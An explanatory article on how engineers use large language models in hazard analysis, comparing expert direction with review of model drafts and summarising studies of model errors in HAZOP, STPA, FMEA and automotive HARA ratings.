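# Expert direction and output review in AI-assisted hazard analysis

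## What do expert direction and output review mean in a hazard analysis?

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Safety engineers carry it out before or during the design and operation of road vehicles, aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and machines. They usually produce a long table of what could go wrong, under what circumstances, with what consequences, and what the design has to do about it. Engineers derive safety requirements from that table, so a hazard missing from it tends to get no safeguard and no test. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) write in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that diligent analysis helps to minimise the harm that system failures do.

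Since 2023, engineers have been trying out large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for this work, partly because it can involve hundreds of entries. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a small system with five components and 20 commands can require 80 entries on unsafe commands and another 320 on their possible causes. A model can draft such entries in minutes.

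An expert can work with the model in two broad ways. Under expert direction, the expert sets the scope, the breakdown of the system and the questions, and decides each step before the next begins. Under output review, the model drafts an analysis, and the expert accepts, corrects or extends it. The choice matters more in hazard analysis than in many kinds of office work, because nobody can check a finished list against the full set of hazards before the system goes into use.

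### Why nobody can verify completeness in advance

Coverage is the share of a system's real hazards that the finished analysis contains. A team can easily count the hazards in its analysis, but it does not know how many the system has. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, gives this as one reason why safety work is hard to test with the kind of benchmark programmers use for code. Novel failure modes are discovered through incidents, often years after the design decisions, and companies tend to keep their incident records private because of liability and intellectual property.

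Even the entries a hazard analysis does contain can't be checked against a single set of correct answers. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised assembly cell and critical in the home of a person with dementia, and Siddique considers both ratings correct. Experienced engineers also disagree for good reasons. In Siddique's example, five of them will draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes) for the same system.

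The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company near the coast of Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When some of the cars travelled by ferry, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Every part had worked as its designers intended. An analyst at the rental company could have examined the device for months without thinking of ferries. A second analysis, by other people or with another method, might have found the hazard and so shown that the original list of hazards was incomplete, but no number of further analyses can prove that a list is complete.

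### Four methods, and where each needs a decision

The common hazard analysis methods replace free brainstorming with a procedure. Each method still needs someone to frame the analysis (draw the system's boundary, break the system into parts, and decide which harms count), generate candidate entries, judge whether each entry is real and how bad it is, and record the outcome with its reasons.

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, began at the British chemical company ICI in the mid-1960s. Elhosary and Moselhi's *Automation for HAZOP Study* (2024) describes how a team divides a plant's drawings into sections called nodes and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with parameters such as flow or pressure. Each pair suggests a deviation, such as less flow, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against it. The team frames the analysis by choosing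 the nodes and stating each one's design intent, meaning what it is supposed to do. The consultancy Primatech warns that a team that picks its deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones, and it ties completeness to how fully the team has defined the design intent. Generating and judging happen in meetings, for which the U.S. Department of Energy (2004) recommends people from design, engineering, operations and maintenance. The international guide, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), treats recording separately, in a procedure that runs from definition and preparation through the examination sessions to documentation and follow-up.

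STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, assumes that accidents also happen when no component has failed, as on the ferries. Analysts name the losses that stakeholders will not accept, the boundary of the system, and the system-level hazards that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. For every command they ask how it could be unsafe, and they write scenarios to explain each unsafe control action. The first half of the method is therefore framing, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it involves much choice, writing that a system is "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". They also advise against hazards that mention a component, such as "brake failure", because they narrow the search in the later steps. Judging means deciding whether a command, in a particular context and a worst-case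 environment, would lead to a hazard. Analysts trace each entry in the record to a hazard and a loss.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components, write down how each can fail, and trace the effects on the whole system. For a car's front radar, the rows might cover a lost signal, a false one and a delayed one. Because the table is organized by component, an accident that arises from the interaction of two working components has no obvious row. Someone still has to think of the failure modes and judge their effects before recording them in the table.

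HARA is the hazard analysis and risk assessment that the standard ISO 26262 requires for road vehicles. Engineers first describe the driving situations in which a malfunction would become dangerous. The standard, as quoted by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, calls for a systematic search at this step and names FMEA and HAZOP as suitable aids. The engineers then rate each dangerous event for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avert the harm). These ratings determine either the ASIL, the integrity level that sets how strict the later safety requirements are, or the label QM, which means that no such level applies. HARA depends heavily on judgment. For example, hard braking for no reason may deserve a different rating on an empty street than on a motorway with a truck close behind. Framing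 comes in earlier, when the engineers describe the driving situations, because they can rate only the situations they have described.

### One command as an example

An automatic emergency braking system uses sensors to detect objects on the road, warns the driver of a likely collision, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, examined how the four methods suit such a system. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's output with the published STPA results, which served as their human expert baseline. The baseline lists four unsafe forms of the command to apply the brakes.

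| Form | Entry in the human baseline, paraphrased | What it could look like on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The absence of a brake command causes a hazard | The car ahead has stopped and no command comes |
| Wrongly given | A brake command comes when there is no risk of collision | The car brakes for a metal sign above the motorway |
| Too late | The command comes too late, so braking is insufficient and a crash threatens | The command comes when a pedestrian is only a few metres away |
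| Too long or too short | Braking of the wrong duration causes a hazard | Braking ends while the car is still rolling towards the obstacle |

The road situations are illustrations, and the baseline itself gives almost no context, which is a weakness by the rules of the *STPA Handbook*. Leveson and Thomas want every unsafe control action to have five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. The context is needed because designers would never include a command that was unsafe everywhere. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four basic types (not provided, provided, wrongly timed, wrong in duration) are "provably complete", so an analyst need not look for a fifth. That proof covers only the types, so an analyst still has to find the contexts, and there can be any number of them for each type.

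The baseline's frame is also debatable. It lists inadequate, inaccurate, delayed or missing sensor signals among its hazards. By the handbook's criteria, a bad sensor signal is a possible cause of a hazard and belongs in a later step. So two competent groups can use the same method and start from different frames, before any model is involved.

### Four questions that separate direction from review

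Suppose an engineer uses a language model to help work out the unsafe control actions for the brake command. We can learn little about how the two will share the work from the method the engineer follows, but we can learn more from the answers to four questions.

- Who sets the frame? Someone decides whether the system ends at the car's own brakes or takes in the driver and the traffic behind, and which losses count. If the prompt holds little more than the name of the system and the name of the method, as in one of the set-ups that Qi and colleagues tried, the model supplies all of this as well.
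- Who generates the entries? The engineer can write them, the model can, or both can.
- Who sees whose work first? To an engineer who already has a list, the model's list is something to compare with. To an engineer who has none, it is the starting point.
- Who decides? For every entry someone has to say whether it stays, changes or goes, and someone has to say when a step is finished. That can happen after each step or once, at the end.

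Expert direction means that the expert sets the frame and decides at each step, though either the expert or the model may write the entries. In output review, the model generates the entries, and the expert sees them before producing any and then decides on them. Unless the expert has set the frame beforehand, it comes from the model's draft, where it is usually not stated.

The definitions of direction and review can overlap. In the workflow that Raeisdanaei and colleagues propose, engineers direct the analysis by writing the losses and hazards and drawing the control structure. The model uses that material to draft unsafe control actions and scenarios, and an engineer reviews the draft, removing entries that do not fit the system and adding others. Qi and colleagues also describe a back-and-forth scheme in which experts study each answer and bring in their own knowledge of the field before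 writing the next question. The experts therefore direct the model from one step to the next and do a small review within each step.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues accurately describe their engineer as "in the loop". The phrase would also be accurate for an engineer who types a single sentence, skims forty rows and signs, or for a team that does all the thinking and has the model number the rows. "Human in the loop" means only that a person is present somewhere in the process, so it is compatible with every possible answer to the four questions. A company that describes its process only in this way has not explained how the analysis was produced.

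### The four arrangements

Siddique sorts the possibilities mainly by which way information flows between expert and model. Below, plainer names are on the left, with the paper's own names beside them.

| Arrangement | Siddique's name | Who generates entries | Who sees whose work first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-first | Serial dependency | The model, then the expert | The expert sees the full draft before starting | The reviewing expert |
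| Human-first | Human-initiated exploration | The expert, then the model | The model receives the expert's completed analysis | The expert, on each suggestion |
| Independent | Independent analysis and synthesis | Experts and model, separately | Nobody sees anything until the merging | A lead analyst |
| Clerical | Tool augmentation | The experts only | The model receives the experts' content | The experts |

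The table has no column for who supplies the frame, because the definitions do not always specify this. In the human-first and clerical arrangements, the experts supply it, since they do the analysis before the model contributes anything substantive. In the model-first arrangement, either the experts or the model can supply it.

In the model-first arrangement, the engineer begins by asking the model for all the ways the brake command could be unsafe. The model might return fifteen rows. The engineer deletes one about a parked car, gives "too late" a limit in seconds, adds a row about icy roads and accepts the rest. Siddique considers this the dominant way of working and attributes its appeal to its apparent efficiency, but cites only a handful of research systems and no survey of companies.

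In the human-first arrangement, the engineer goes through the four forms alone and writes down contexts for each, such as the stopped car, the pedestrian between parked vans, and the overhead sign. The model receives the list only after it is finished, with a request to identify gaps, other paths by which a fault could spread, or further failure modes. It might suggest that braking could end early if the radar loses the car ahead in heavy spray. The engineer then accepts or rejects the suggestion. In Siddique's definition, the model can add to the expert's list but cannot change what is already there.

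In the independent arrangement, a team analyses the brake command in a meeting while someone else runs the model on the same command, and neither side sees the other's list. A lead analyst then merges the lists and may find that "brakes release early" and "braking ends before standstill" describe the same hazard. The lists may also conflict, for example if the team treats needless light braking as a nuisance and the model lists it as a hazard. The team has to decide beforehand how much of the framing, such as the control structure, both sides will share. A shared control structure makes the lists easy to compare, but anything it leaves out is likely to be missing from both.

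In the clerical arrangement, the model does none of the safety reasoning. The engineers write the unsafe forms of the brake command, and the model puts them into the five-part format, numbers them, cross-references the relevant clauses of a standard and fills in the template. Siddique's condition for this arrangement is that reasoning and paperwork stay clearly separate. That boundary is easy to cross, because a request for analysis can look like form-filling. For example, if the engineers leave the context column half empty and someone asks the model to complete it, the model does part of the analysis, because whether a brake command is unsafe depends on its context.

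Real projects mix the arrangements. A team may draw the control structure by hand, let the model draft the unsafe control actions, write the scenarios itself before asking the model to find gaps, and leave the cross-references to the model. Human-first work can also become nearly model-first over time, for example when an engineer under deadline pressure writes three hurried lines and the model extends the list to thirty.

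### Wrong entries and missing entries

A hazard analysis can contain a wrong or irrelevant entry (an error of commission) or miss a hazard (an error of omission). The parked car in the model's draft was an error of commission. A reviewer who reads that row can ask whether the situation could arise, whether the command would do harm in it, and which hazard it leads to. Most of the handbook's advice on reviewing unsafe control actions likewise applies to entries that are already written. Leveson and Thomas tell reviewers to check that each entry has a context, that the context describes actual conditions rather than a controller's possibly incorrect information about them, and that the entry is linked to a hazard.

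If a draft lacks the row about heavy spray, the other rows still read well, and nothing in them would lead a reviewer to ask about radar in the rain. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to think of the hazard, which takes the same knowledge and the same kind of effort as writing the analysis. A reviewer who finds omissions is therefore also generating part of the analysis.

A fixed structure helps because some omissions show up as blanks. The handbook's timing category covers commands that come too early as well as too late, but the human baseline mentions only too late. An engineer who compares the baseline with the template will see the difference and can ask whether early braking might hurt anyone, perhaps by unsettling the car just as the driver steers around the obstacle. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, wants to extend this principle to scenarios through a formal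 structure, and one of its stated goals is to let people review completeness and find gaps. The handbook also advises reviewers to recheck every type of unsafe control action that an analyst marked as not applicable. If an unsafe control action matches none of the listed hazards, a hazard may be missing from the list. The handbook recommends keeping that list to about seven to ten items, partly because missing items are harder to spot in a longer one.

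All of these aids work inside the frame. Suppose a team describes the contexts of the brake command by speed, type of object, light, road surface and the driver's reaction, with three values for each. That makes 243 contexts and, with four unsafe forms, 972 combinations, and a patient reviewer could check them all. If nobody thought of the vehicle behind, the grid would still have no blank cell to show that a condition was missing. Adding that condition, again with three values, would bring the count to 2,916, so the original grid would have left out 1,944 combinations.

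Reviewers can also create omissions. If an engineer deletes a true hazard as irrelevant, the analysis has the same gap as if the model had never produced it, unless the team records what it deleted and why. The final document gives little help in finding either kind of omission. Siddique describes two FMEA tables that look identical on paper. For one, people reasoned thoroughly about the hazards and a model only formatted the results. For the other, a model wrote the list of failure modes and reviewers accepted it without exploring any further. An assessor who has only the tables cannot tell how each was produced.

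## Which parts of a hazard analysis do models get wrong?

The expert who directs a model or reviews its draft has to correct its errors, so this section starts with uncorrected output. The largest set of measurements comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 3,000 anonymised HARA cases from industrial projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them.

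All the cases involve the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested. They differ in the road, the weather, the visibility, the speeds, and who else is nearby and how far away. Certified functional-safety engineers had analysed the cases in workshops, and their answers are the reference. The models first described the hazardous event, the hazard and the persons at risk. They then rated exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL through a lookup table. They also wrote a safety goal and estimated how long the car could tolerate the fault before harm might occur. For each case, the model received three worked examples from a separate part of the data.

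The models did badly on the ratings. The best macro-F1 score for the ASIL was 0.261 out of 1, from GPT-5.5 working from the examples alone.

### What a macro-F1 of 0.261 means

For ASIL B, precision is the share of the model's B ratings that the experts also rated B, and recall is the share of the experts' B cases that the model rated B. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

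Suppose that of 100 cases, 70 are rated QM, 15 A, 10 B and 5 C. A model that always answers QM has an accuracy of 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.21 because its F1 is 0.82 for QM and 0 for the other three classes. SAFARI's labels also lean towards QM, so accuracy alone would overstate the ability of a model that answers QM by default. GPT-5.5's accuracy in its best run was 41.5%.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a small program that doesn't use a language model. It gives the top severity rating whenever the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. It rates controllability by whether anyone is driving and whether the other road user is already inside the safe distance. Each of the nine models ran with two different prompts, giving 18 set-ups to compare with the program.

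| Rating | Macro-F1 of the program | Best macro-F1 of any model | Set-ups that the program beat (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 5 |

The models may judge badly, or the input fields may not contain enough to recover what the experts decided, since people in a workshop know things about a vehicle that they don't record in a table. Two engineers reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest, which suggests that the ratings are not arbitrary. However, the engineers seem to have checked existing ratings, and two people agree more easily when they do that than when they rate from scratch.

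### How one wrong rating changes the ASIL

The ASIL lookup table in ISO 26262 is equivalent to adding three scores. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 (easy to control) to 3 (hard or impossible to control). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A zero on any of the three also means no ASIL applies.

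In one SAFARI case, a car is slowing down at an urban junction, at 40 km/h, while a vulnerable road user crosses the lane 33 metres ahead. At a steady 40 km/h, the car would cover that distance in about three seconds. The experts rated exposure 4, severity 3 and controllability 1, for a total of 8 and a result of ASIL B. The model gave the same ratings for exposure and severity but rated controllability 3, which raised the total to 10 and the result to ASIL D. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model focused on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the room the driver had to react.

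An ASIL that is too high leads to unnecessary engineering work, while one that is too low leaves out requirements that the experts thought the car needed. In the extreme case, the model rates a hazard QM, meaning no ASIL, when the experts thought it needed one.

### Asking the model to reason in writing

The second prompt required the models to set out their causal reasoning before they answered (chain-of-thought prompting). Macro-F1 fell for both controllability and severity in all nine models. Across all the models, the share of ASIL A to C cases that they wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the strictest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

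This does not show up in overall accuracy, which rose with written reasoning for at least six of the nine models. Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest in the test. In data skewed towards QM, a model can gain accuracy just by answering QM more often.

It is unclear why written reasoning lowers the ratings. The junction case can't explain it, because there the model underestimated the driver's ability to cope. One guess is that a model that describes the event step by step may also describe the driver escaping. Written reasoning did improve the estimates of how long the car could tolerate the fault, for every model except GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues kept the reasoning prompt partly because people can audit a written trace, but in this test the ratings that came with an explanation were more often too low, which is the dangerous direction.

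### Are the hazard descriptions any better?

Wu and colleagues conclude that models often write plausible hazard narratives but are weak at classifying risk. Their scores only partly support this. They had another model, Qwen3.6-Max, score each description from 1 to 5 against the experts' text, then rescaled the scores to 0–1. As a check, certified engineers scored 180 outputs, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's (rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.95).

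Every model that worked from examples alone scored at least 0.956 on coverage of the persons at risk. However, the type of road user nearby is one of the input fields, so a model can get much of this right by copying. Scores were much lower for causal logic, which measures whether the description keeps the chain of events and the circumstances that the experts described. The best was 0.200, which corresponds to an average mark of 1.8 out of 5 if a mark of 1 became 0 and a mark of 5 became 1. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.971 on persons at risk, 0.626 on physical consequences and 0.197 on causal logic, so its mean of 0.598 could be mistaken for middling competence at all three.

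In one example where the model scored low, the experts wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car unexpectedly accelerates on a straight urban road and rear-ends the vehicle ahead. The model's version is plausible and gives a reader no reason to question it, but it omits the slope and the distance, which both affect whether the driver can still avoid the crash. The scenario printed by Wu and colleagues includes the distance but no slope. If the model's input had no slope either, part of the low score reflects missing information. However, the printed scenario doesn't say the road is straight, so the model seems to have assumed the most ordinary kind of road.

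SAFARI also supplies the model with the malfunction and the vehicle-level hazard. It therefore measures how well a model elaborates on and rates a hazard that someone has already found, for a single class of malfunction. It can't show whether models are good at finding hazards. The gap between "good" descriptions and "bad" ratings also compares two different kinds of score, because a judge marked the descriptions and the ratings were scored with macro-F1.

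### From a drawing to a complete worksheet

A test that starts from a drawing comes closer to measuring whether a model can find hazards. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. Each model had to produce a whole HAZOP worksheet, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

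The worksheets scored high on text similarity, with F1 scores above 86% for every model, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid in meaning. Both results are possible because HAZOP worksheets repeat a small vocabulary. "Valve fails closed, no flow to the reactor" and "valve fails open, no flow to the reactor" share almost every word, but only the first makes sense for a valve in the feed line. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of them were valid.

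The models' safeguards were also heavily skewed towards procedures, which rely on people, such as an operator checking a level every hour. Equipment such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown works without anyone remembering to act. An hourly check may be sensible in any single row, but the analysis is weak when row after row relies on an operator and hardly any include equipment.

Lee and colleagues used one diagram and one expert worksheet, and tested models from the GPT-4o generation. Better prompts might also help. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) combined multi-step prompts, worked examples and written reasoning to analyse a portable water production system. They had system experts judge the output's coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They present the model as a possible aid to the early stages of hazard identification, but still advise caution.

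### Component tables and risk scores

FMEA is easier for models to start because the rows follow from the parts in a diagram. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026), general-purpose models read architecture diagrams of several automotive systems and filled in the whole table. Measured against an expert-validated reference, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70% to 90% accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detectability. Badly drawn diagrams markedly reduced precision, and the models could not reliably propose new ways to detect failures.

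The risk scores were again the weaker part, but by much less than SAFARI's results would suggest. Part of the difference may come from using accuracy as the measure, which doesn't penalise a model for failing on rare classes. The tasks also differ, because scoring the severity of a component's failure doesn't require judging whether a particular driver on a particular road could still avoid an accident.

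Results were similar for consumer products. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked models to list failure modes and fill in FMEA tables for six products. According to Siddique's summary, the models were adequate at imagining hazards but struggled with quantitative risk assessment. Together, the studies suggest that models are better at listing hazards than at rating them, but so few of the HAZOP scenarios were valid that the studies don't justify trusting the lists.

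### Following a method from start to finish

A model can get individual ratings and entries wrong, and it can also make errors in the procedure. The most detailed account of procedural errors comes from a neighbouring field, human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make mistakes in an emergency. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear plant, one simple and one with several further failures. They then had the model analyse both scenarios with IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two experts in the method annotated the result.

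The scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic indications and complications. But the model had no plant data to work from, and Hildebrandt and Arigi note that two of its pressure settings may belong to different plant designs.

The experts found more fault with the analysis, which began by listing six failure events and skipped the operational narrative, timeline and task analysis that should come first. It also split up events that belong together. For example, it listed cooling the reactor system and lowering its pressure separately, although analysts commonly treat them as one event because operators alternate between the two and each affects the other. It used "teamwork" where the method's term is "interteam coordination", and it listed influences that improve performance, which the method doesn't include. It also named the dominant failure modes before anyone had calculated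 a probability.

Hildebrandt and Arigi suspect that the training data mixed several methods without clear boundaries. The test covers only one model and two related scenarios, so it can't show how often such errors occur. It does show a kind of error that scoring each entry separately would miss, because most of the six failure events were reasonable concerns. The experts said they were "not incorrect", but not at the level the method requires.

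In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when ChatGPT and Gemini applied STPA and FRAM on their own. FRAM is a method for analysing how ordinary variation in a system's functions can combine to cause an accident. Neither model built properly on its own earlier outputs or applied systems thinking, which is the reason to choose these two methods over a component table.

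### Errors on the page and errors of absence

A reader who knows the subject can spot many of these errors. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), the user asked for system-level hazards of a satellite. ChatGPT's answer included a failure of the onboard processing unit, along with a claim that the hazards followed the STPA guideline. The *STPA Handbook* excludes component failures like this one at this step. A vague constraint such as "the system should be safe" is equally easy to spot. A citation of a nonexistent standard is a little harder to catch because someone has to look it up.

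Earlier work found similar errors. Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on STPA, and according to Siddique, about half of the unsafe control actions it wrote needed expert correction. Siddique also cites *From hallucinations to hazards*, a 2026 benchmark in *Safety Science* that found large differences between categories of hazard. If that holds generally, good output on one type of hazard doesn't mean that output on another will be as good. These second-hand summaries need some care, because Siddique's paper credits Lee and colleagues' HAZOP study to Qi and names one author for the 2026 benchmark in its text and another in its references.

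Other errors are omissions that a reviewer can find only by comparing the analysis with a template. Examples are the missing operational narrative in the nuclear analysis and a failure mode that the model left out without marking it as not applicable.

The remaining errors are omissions, so nothing in the text shows them. The sentence about the urban road doesn't mention the slope, and the column of operator checks leaves out the automatic shutdown. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) reports a clear example, although the task was to interpret sensor readings rather than to write a hazard analysis. Five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were nearly perfect when a single reading exceeded its limit. When several readings were high at once but each stayed under its own limit, none of the five gave a precautionary warning in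 any of the scenarios tested. Someone who read only the models' answers would see the correct alarms but have no indication that a warning was missing.

A wrong QM rating is a visible error that can lead to an omission. A reviewer can see the rating in its cell and question it, though that doesn't mean reviewers do. If nobody questions it, the safety requirements that an ASIL would have triggered never get written.

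Most of these studies provide little evidence about the worst omission, a whole hazard that the model leaves out. The share of valid scenarios is based only on what the model wrote, so every scenario in a worksheet could be valid even if half of the hazards were missing. Recall is a better measure of omissions, but it requires a list of hazards to compare with, and a hazard missing from that list can't lower the score. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports a hazard recall of 92, presumably per cent, for a safety-analysis system, with the dismantling of electric-car battery modules as its case study. That system combines the model with STPA and FMEA, so the figure doesn't describe an unaided model.

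### Newer models

There seem to be no published tests of GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 on hazard analysis. The figures above cover models up to GPT-5.5, and several are for much older ones. The newest models may rate controllability better than the tested ones.

The closest work is *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026), which describes an STPA tool run with several models, including Claude Opus 4.8. For every combination of controller and command, the tool creates four empty slots, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply.

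Tetteh and colleagues scored the output for stability between runs and for coverage of 29 principles, such as writing measurable constraints and disclosing limitations. They measured coverage with a program that searches the text for wording that matches each principle. A language model judging the same coverage agreed with the program only modestly (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Neither the stability score nor the coverage score measures agreement with an expert's hazard analysis, so an analysis of the braking system could satisfy all 29 principles and still leave out the truck behind.

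## Does directing the model find more hazards?

Directing the model step by step seems to find more hazards than giving it a single instruction. The most detailed experiment on the subject does not show whether step-by-step direction also finds more than a careful review of a finished draft.

Qi and colleagues ran that experiment in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. They had ChatGPT apply STPA to the emergency braking system and to electricity demand management, which shifts or cuts customers' power use when the grid is short of capacity. As a baseline, they used human experts' published analyses: the four braking entries shown in the first section and six entries for a request for extra electrical capacity.

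### One instruction, a series of instructions, or a conversation

In the first arrangement, which Qi and colleagues call one-off simplex collaboration, the experts name the system, ask for an STPA, and accept the answer as given. In the second, recurring simplex, they send a separate question for each step of STPA but don't analyse each answer before sending the next question. In the third, recurring duplex, they study each answer, correct it with their own knowledge of the field, and base the next question on the corrected version. Simplex means that information flows one way, and duplex means that it flows both ways.

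| | One instruction | Step by step, answers not analysed | Step by step, experts analyse each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking entries found, of the 4 in the baseline | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hazards and causes identified | Partially | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Expert skill needed | None | A little | A lot |
| Time | Low | Middle | High |
| Difficulty | Low | Low | High |

With the single instruction, the model missed braking without any risk of collision and braking of the wrong duration. The researchers were also generous in counting its two matches. They accepted "failure of the sensor to detect an obstacle" as a match for a missing brake command, although that failure is only a possible cause of one.

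The second arrangement produced five entries on braking: too late, too hard, too weakly, for no reason, and too weakly at high speed or under a heavy load. Qi and colleagues write in their main text that the arrangement found everything in the baseline and more, but their appendix matches only three of the four baseline entries. None of the five entries describes brakes that never come on.

The second arrangement did better on the electricity system. ChatGPT gave twelve entries, and the first five broadly agreed with the published analysis. The researchers thought the human team should have considered three of the others: conflicting commands, unstable prices and unauthorised manipulation.

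The time ratings come from counting exchanges. The first arrangement took one exchange, and the other two took five or six each. The third clearly took more time than the others because it also included the experts' own analysis, but there are no figures in hours to show how much more.

### Who found the fourth entry?

For the third arrangement, Qi and colleagues print both ChatGPT's answers and the experts' revised lists. ChatGPT again gave five entries on braking, and again none describes brakes that never come on. The experts added that case themselves, as the first entry on their list. The directed model therefore covered no more of the baseline than the model whose answers nobody had analysed.

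This still counts in favour of the arrangement, because a safety team cares more about the finished analysis than about who contributed which row. But it's weak evidence that directing a model helps it find more hazards. It may only show that experts find hazards when they spend time on a problem.

The experts' lists also left out some of ChatGPT's entries. ChatGPT had pointed out that the brakes might not release after the danger had passed, which could stop the car unexpectedly in traffic, but the experts' printed list doesn't include this. In the electricity analysis, ChatGPT listed requests for too much and too little capacity, which correspond to two of the six baseline entries, and the experts' list contains neither. The team merged its lists with ChatGPT's answers at the end of each step, so these entries may have survived. Still, an expert who rewrites each answer could lose a good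 entry at any step.

One row on the experts' electricity list, a failure to provide capacity limits after they have changed, matches the published baseline word for word and was not in ChatGPT's answer. The experts had also replaced ChatGPT's generic control structure with one built from the components in the published analysis. They most likely had the baseline at hand while working. That would explain why the third arrangement recovered the baseline, and it would mean that only the entries beyond the baseline are evidence for the method.

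### Other differences between the three arrangements

The arrangements also differed in scope. The single instruction covered the whole braking system, while in the other two arrangements the experts asked only about the braking module, which they chose because the baseline covered it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pointing ChatGPT at the right component. Engineers normally choose components when they direct an analysis, but in a real project they have no published baseline to guide the choice.

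Chance may have contributed too. Qi and colleagues noticed that slightly rewording a question could change the number of hazards, and that repeating the same question could produce a different answer. They seem to have compared only one conversation per arrangement. Because the baseline had only four braking entries, one lucky answer changes the result by 25 percentage points.

The best arrangement also used the most expert labour. A fair test would give a second group of experts the same number of hours without a model. The published baselines can't replace that group, because nobody knows how many hours they took. Experts also judged which entries were correct. Two independent teams validated the results, which helps, but the researchers acknowledge that correctness depends on the judge's background.

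No expert reviewed a finished draft in any of the three arrangements, which is the most important gap for choosing between direction and review. Thomas (2024) came close to this in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*. He gave ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook*, had it analyse a generic satellite, reviewed the results and asked for corrections where needed. But because he used a satellite, his results can't be compared with those from a study of a braking system. In the Qi experiment, ChatGPT also answered before the experts at every step, so the experiment can't show whether the experts would have done better by writing first.

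The model was a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models may need less help. Kaya and colleagues still found weaknesses when they let ChatGPT and Gemini work alone in 2025, but that study also predates the current models.

The scores are therefore weak evidence that directing the model helps, but the mechanism behind them is more convincing. Each step of STPA uses the previous step's output, so an early error carries over. In the second arrangement, ChatGPT's control structure left out the driver and the surroundings, so an analyst continuing from it would have no reason to ask about commands between the driver and the car. In the third, the experts added the driver, the driver's display, the surroundings and the power supply before anyone asked about unsafe commands. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) likewise argues that clearly defined sub-tasks suit language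 models better than open-ended requests, though it does not measure the difference.

### Studies closer to engineering practice

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, explains in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that a HARA usually takes expert workshops and several rounds of review before the set of hazardous events is comprehensive enough. It considers a single request to list hazards unsuited to this work because the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. That is a reason to break the work into steps, but it doesn't show how many more hazards the steps would find.

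*Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2024) describes a tool that keeps engineers involved in every decision of a HARA and offers them arguments, examples and proposed ratings. In a small case study, the engineers benefited from the extra reasoning. The tool is therefore promising as a form of direction, but this benefit doesn't measure how many hazards the engineers found or missed.

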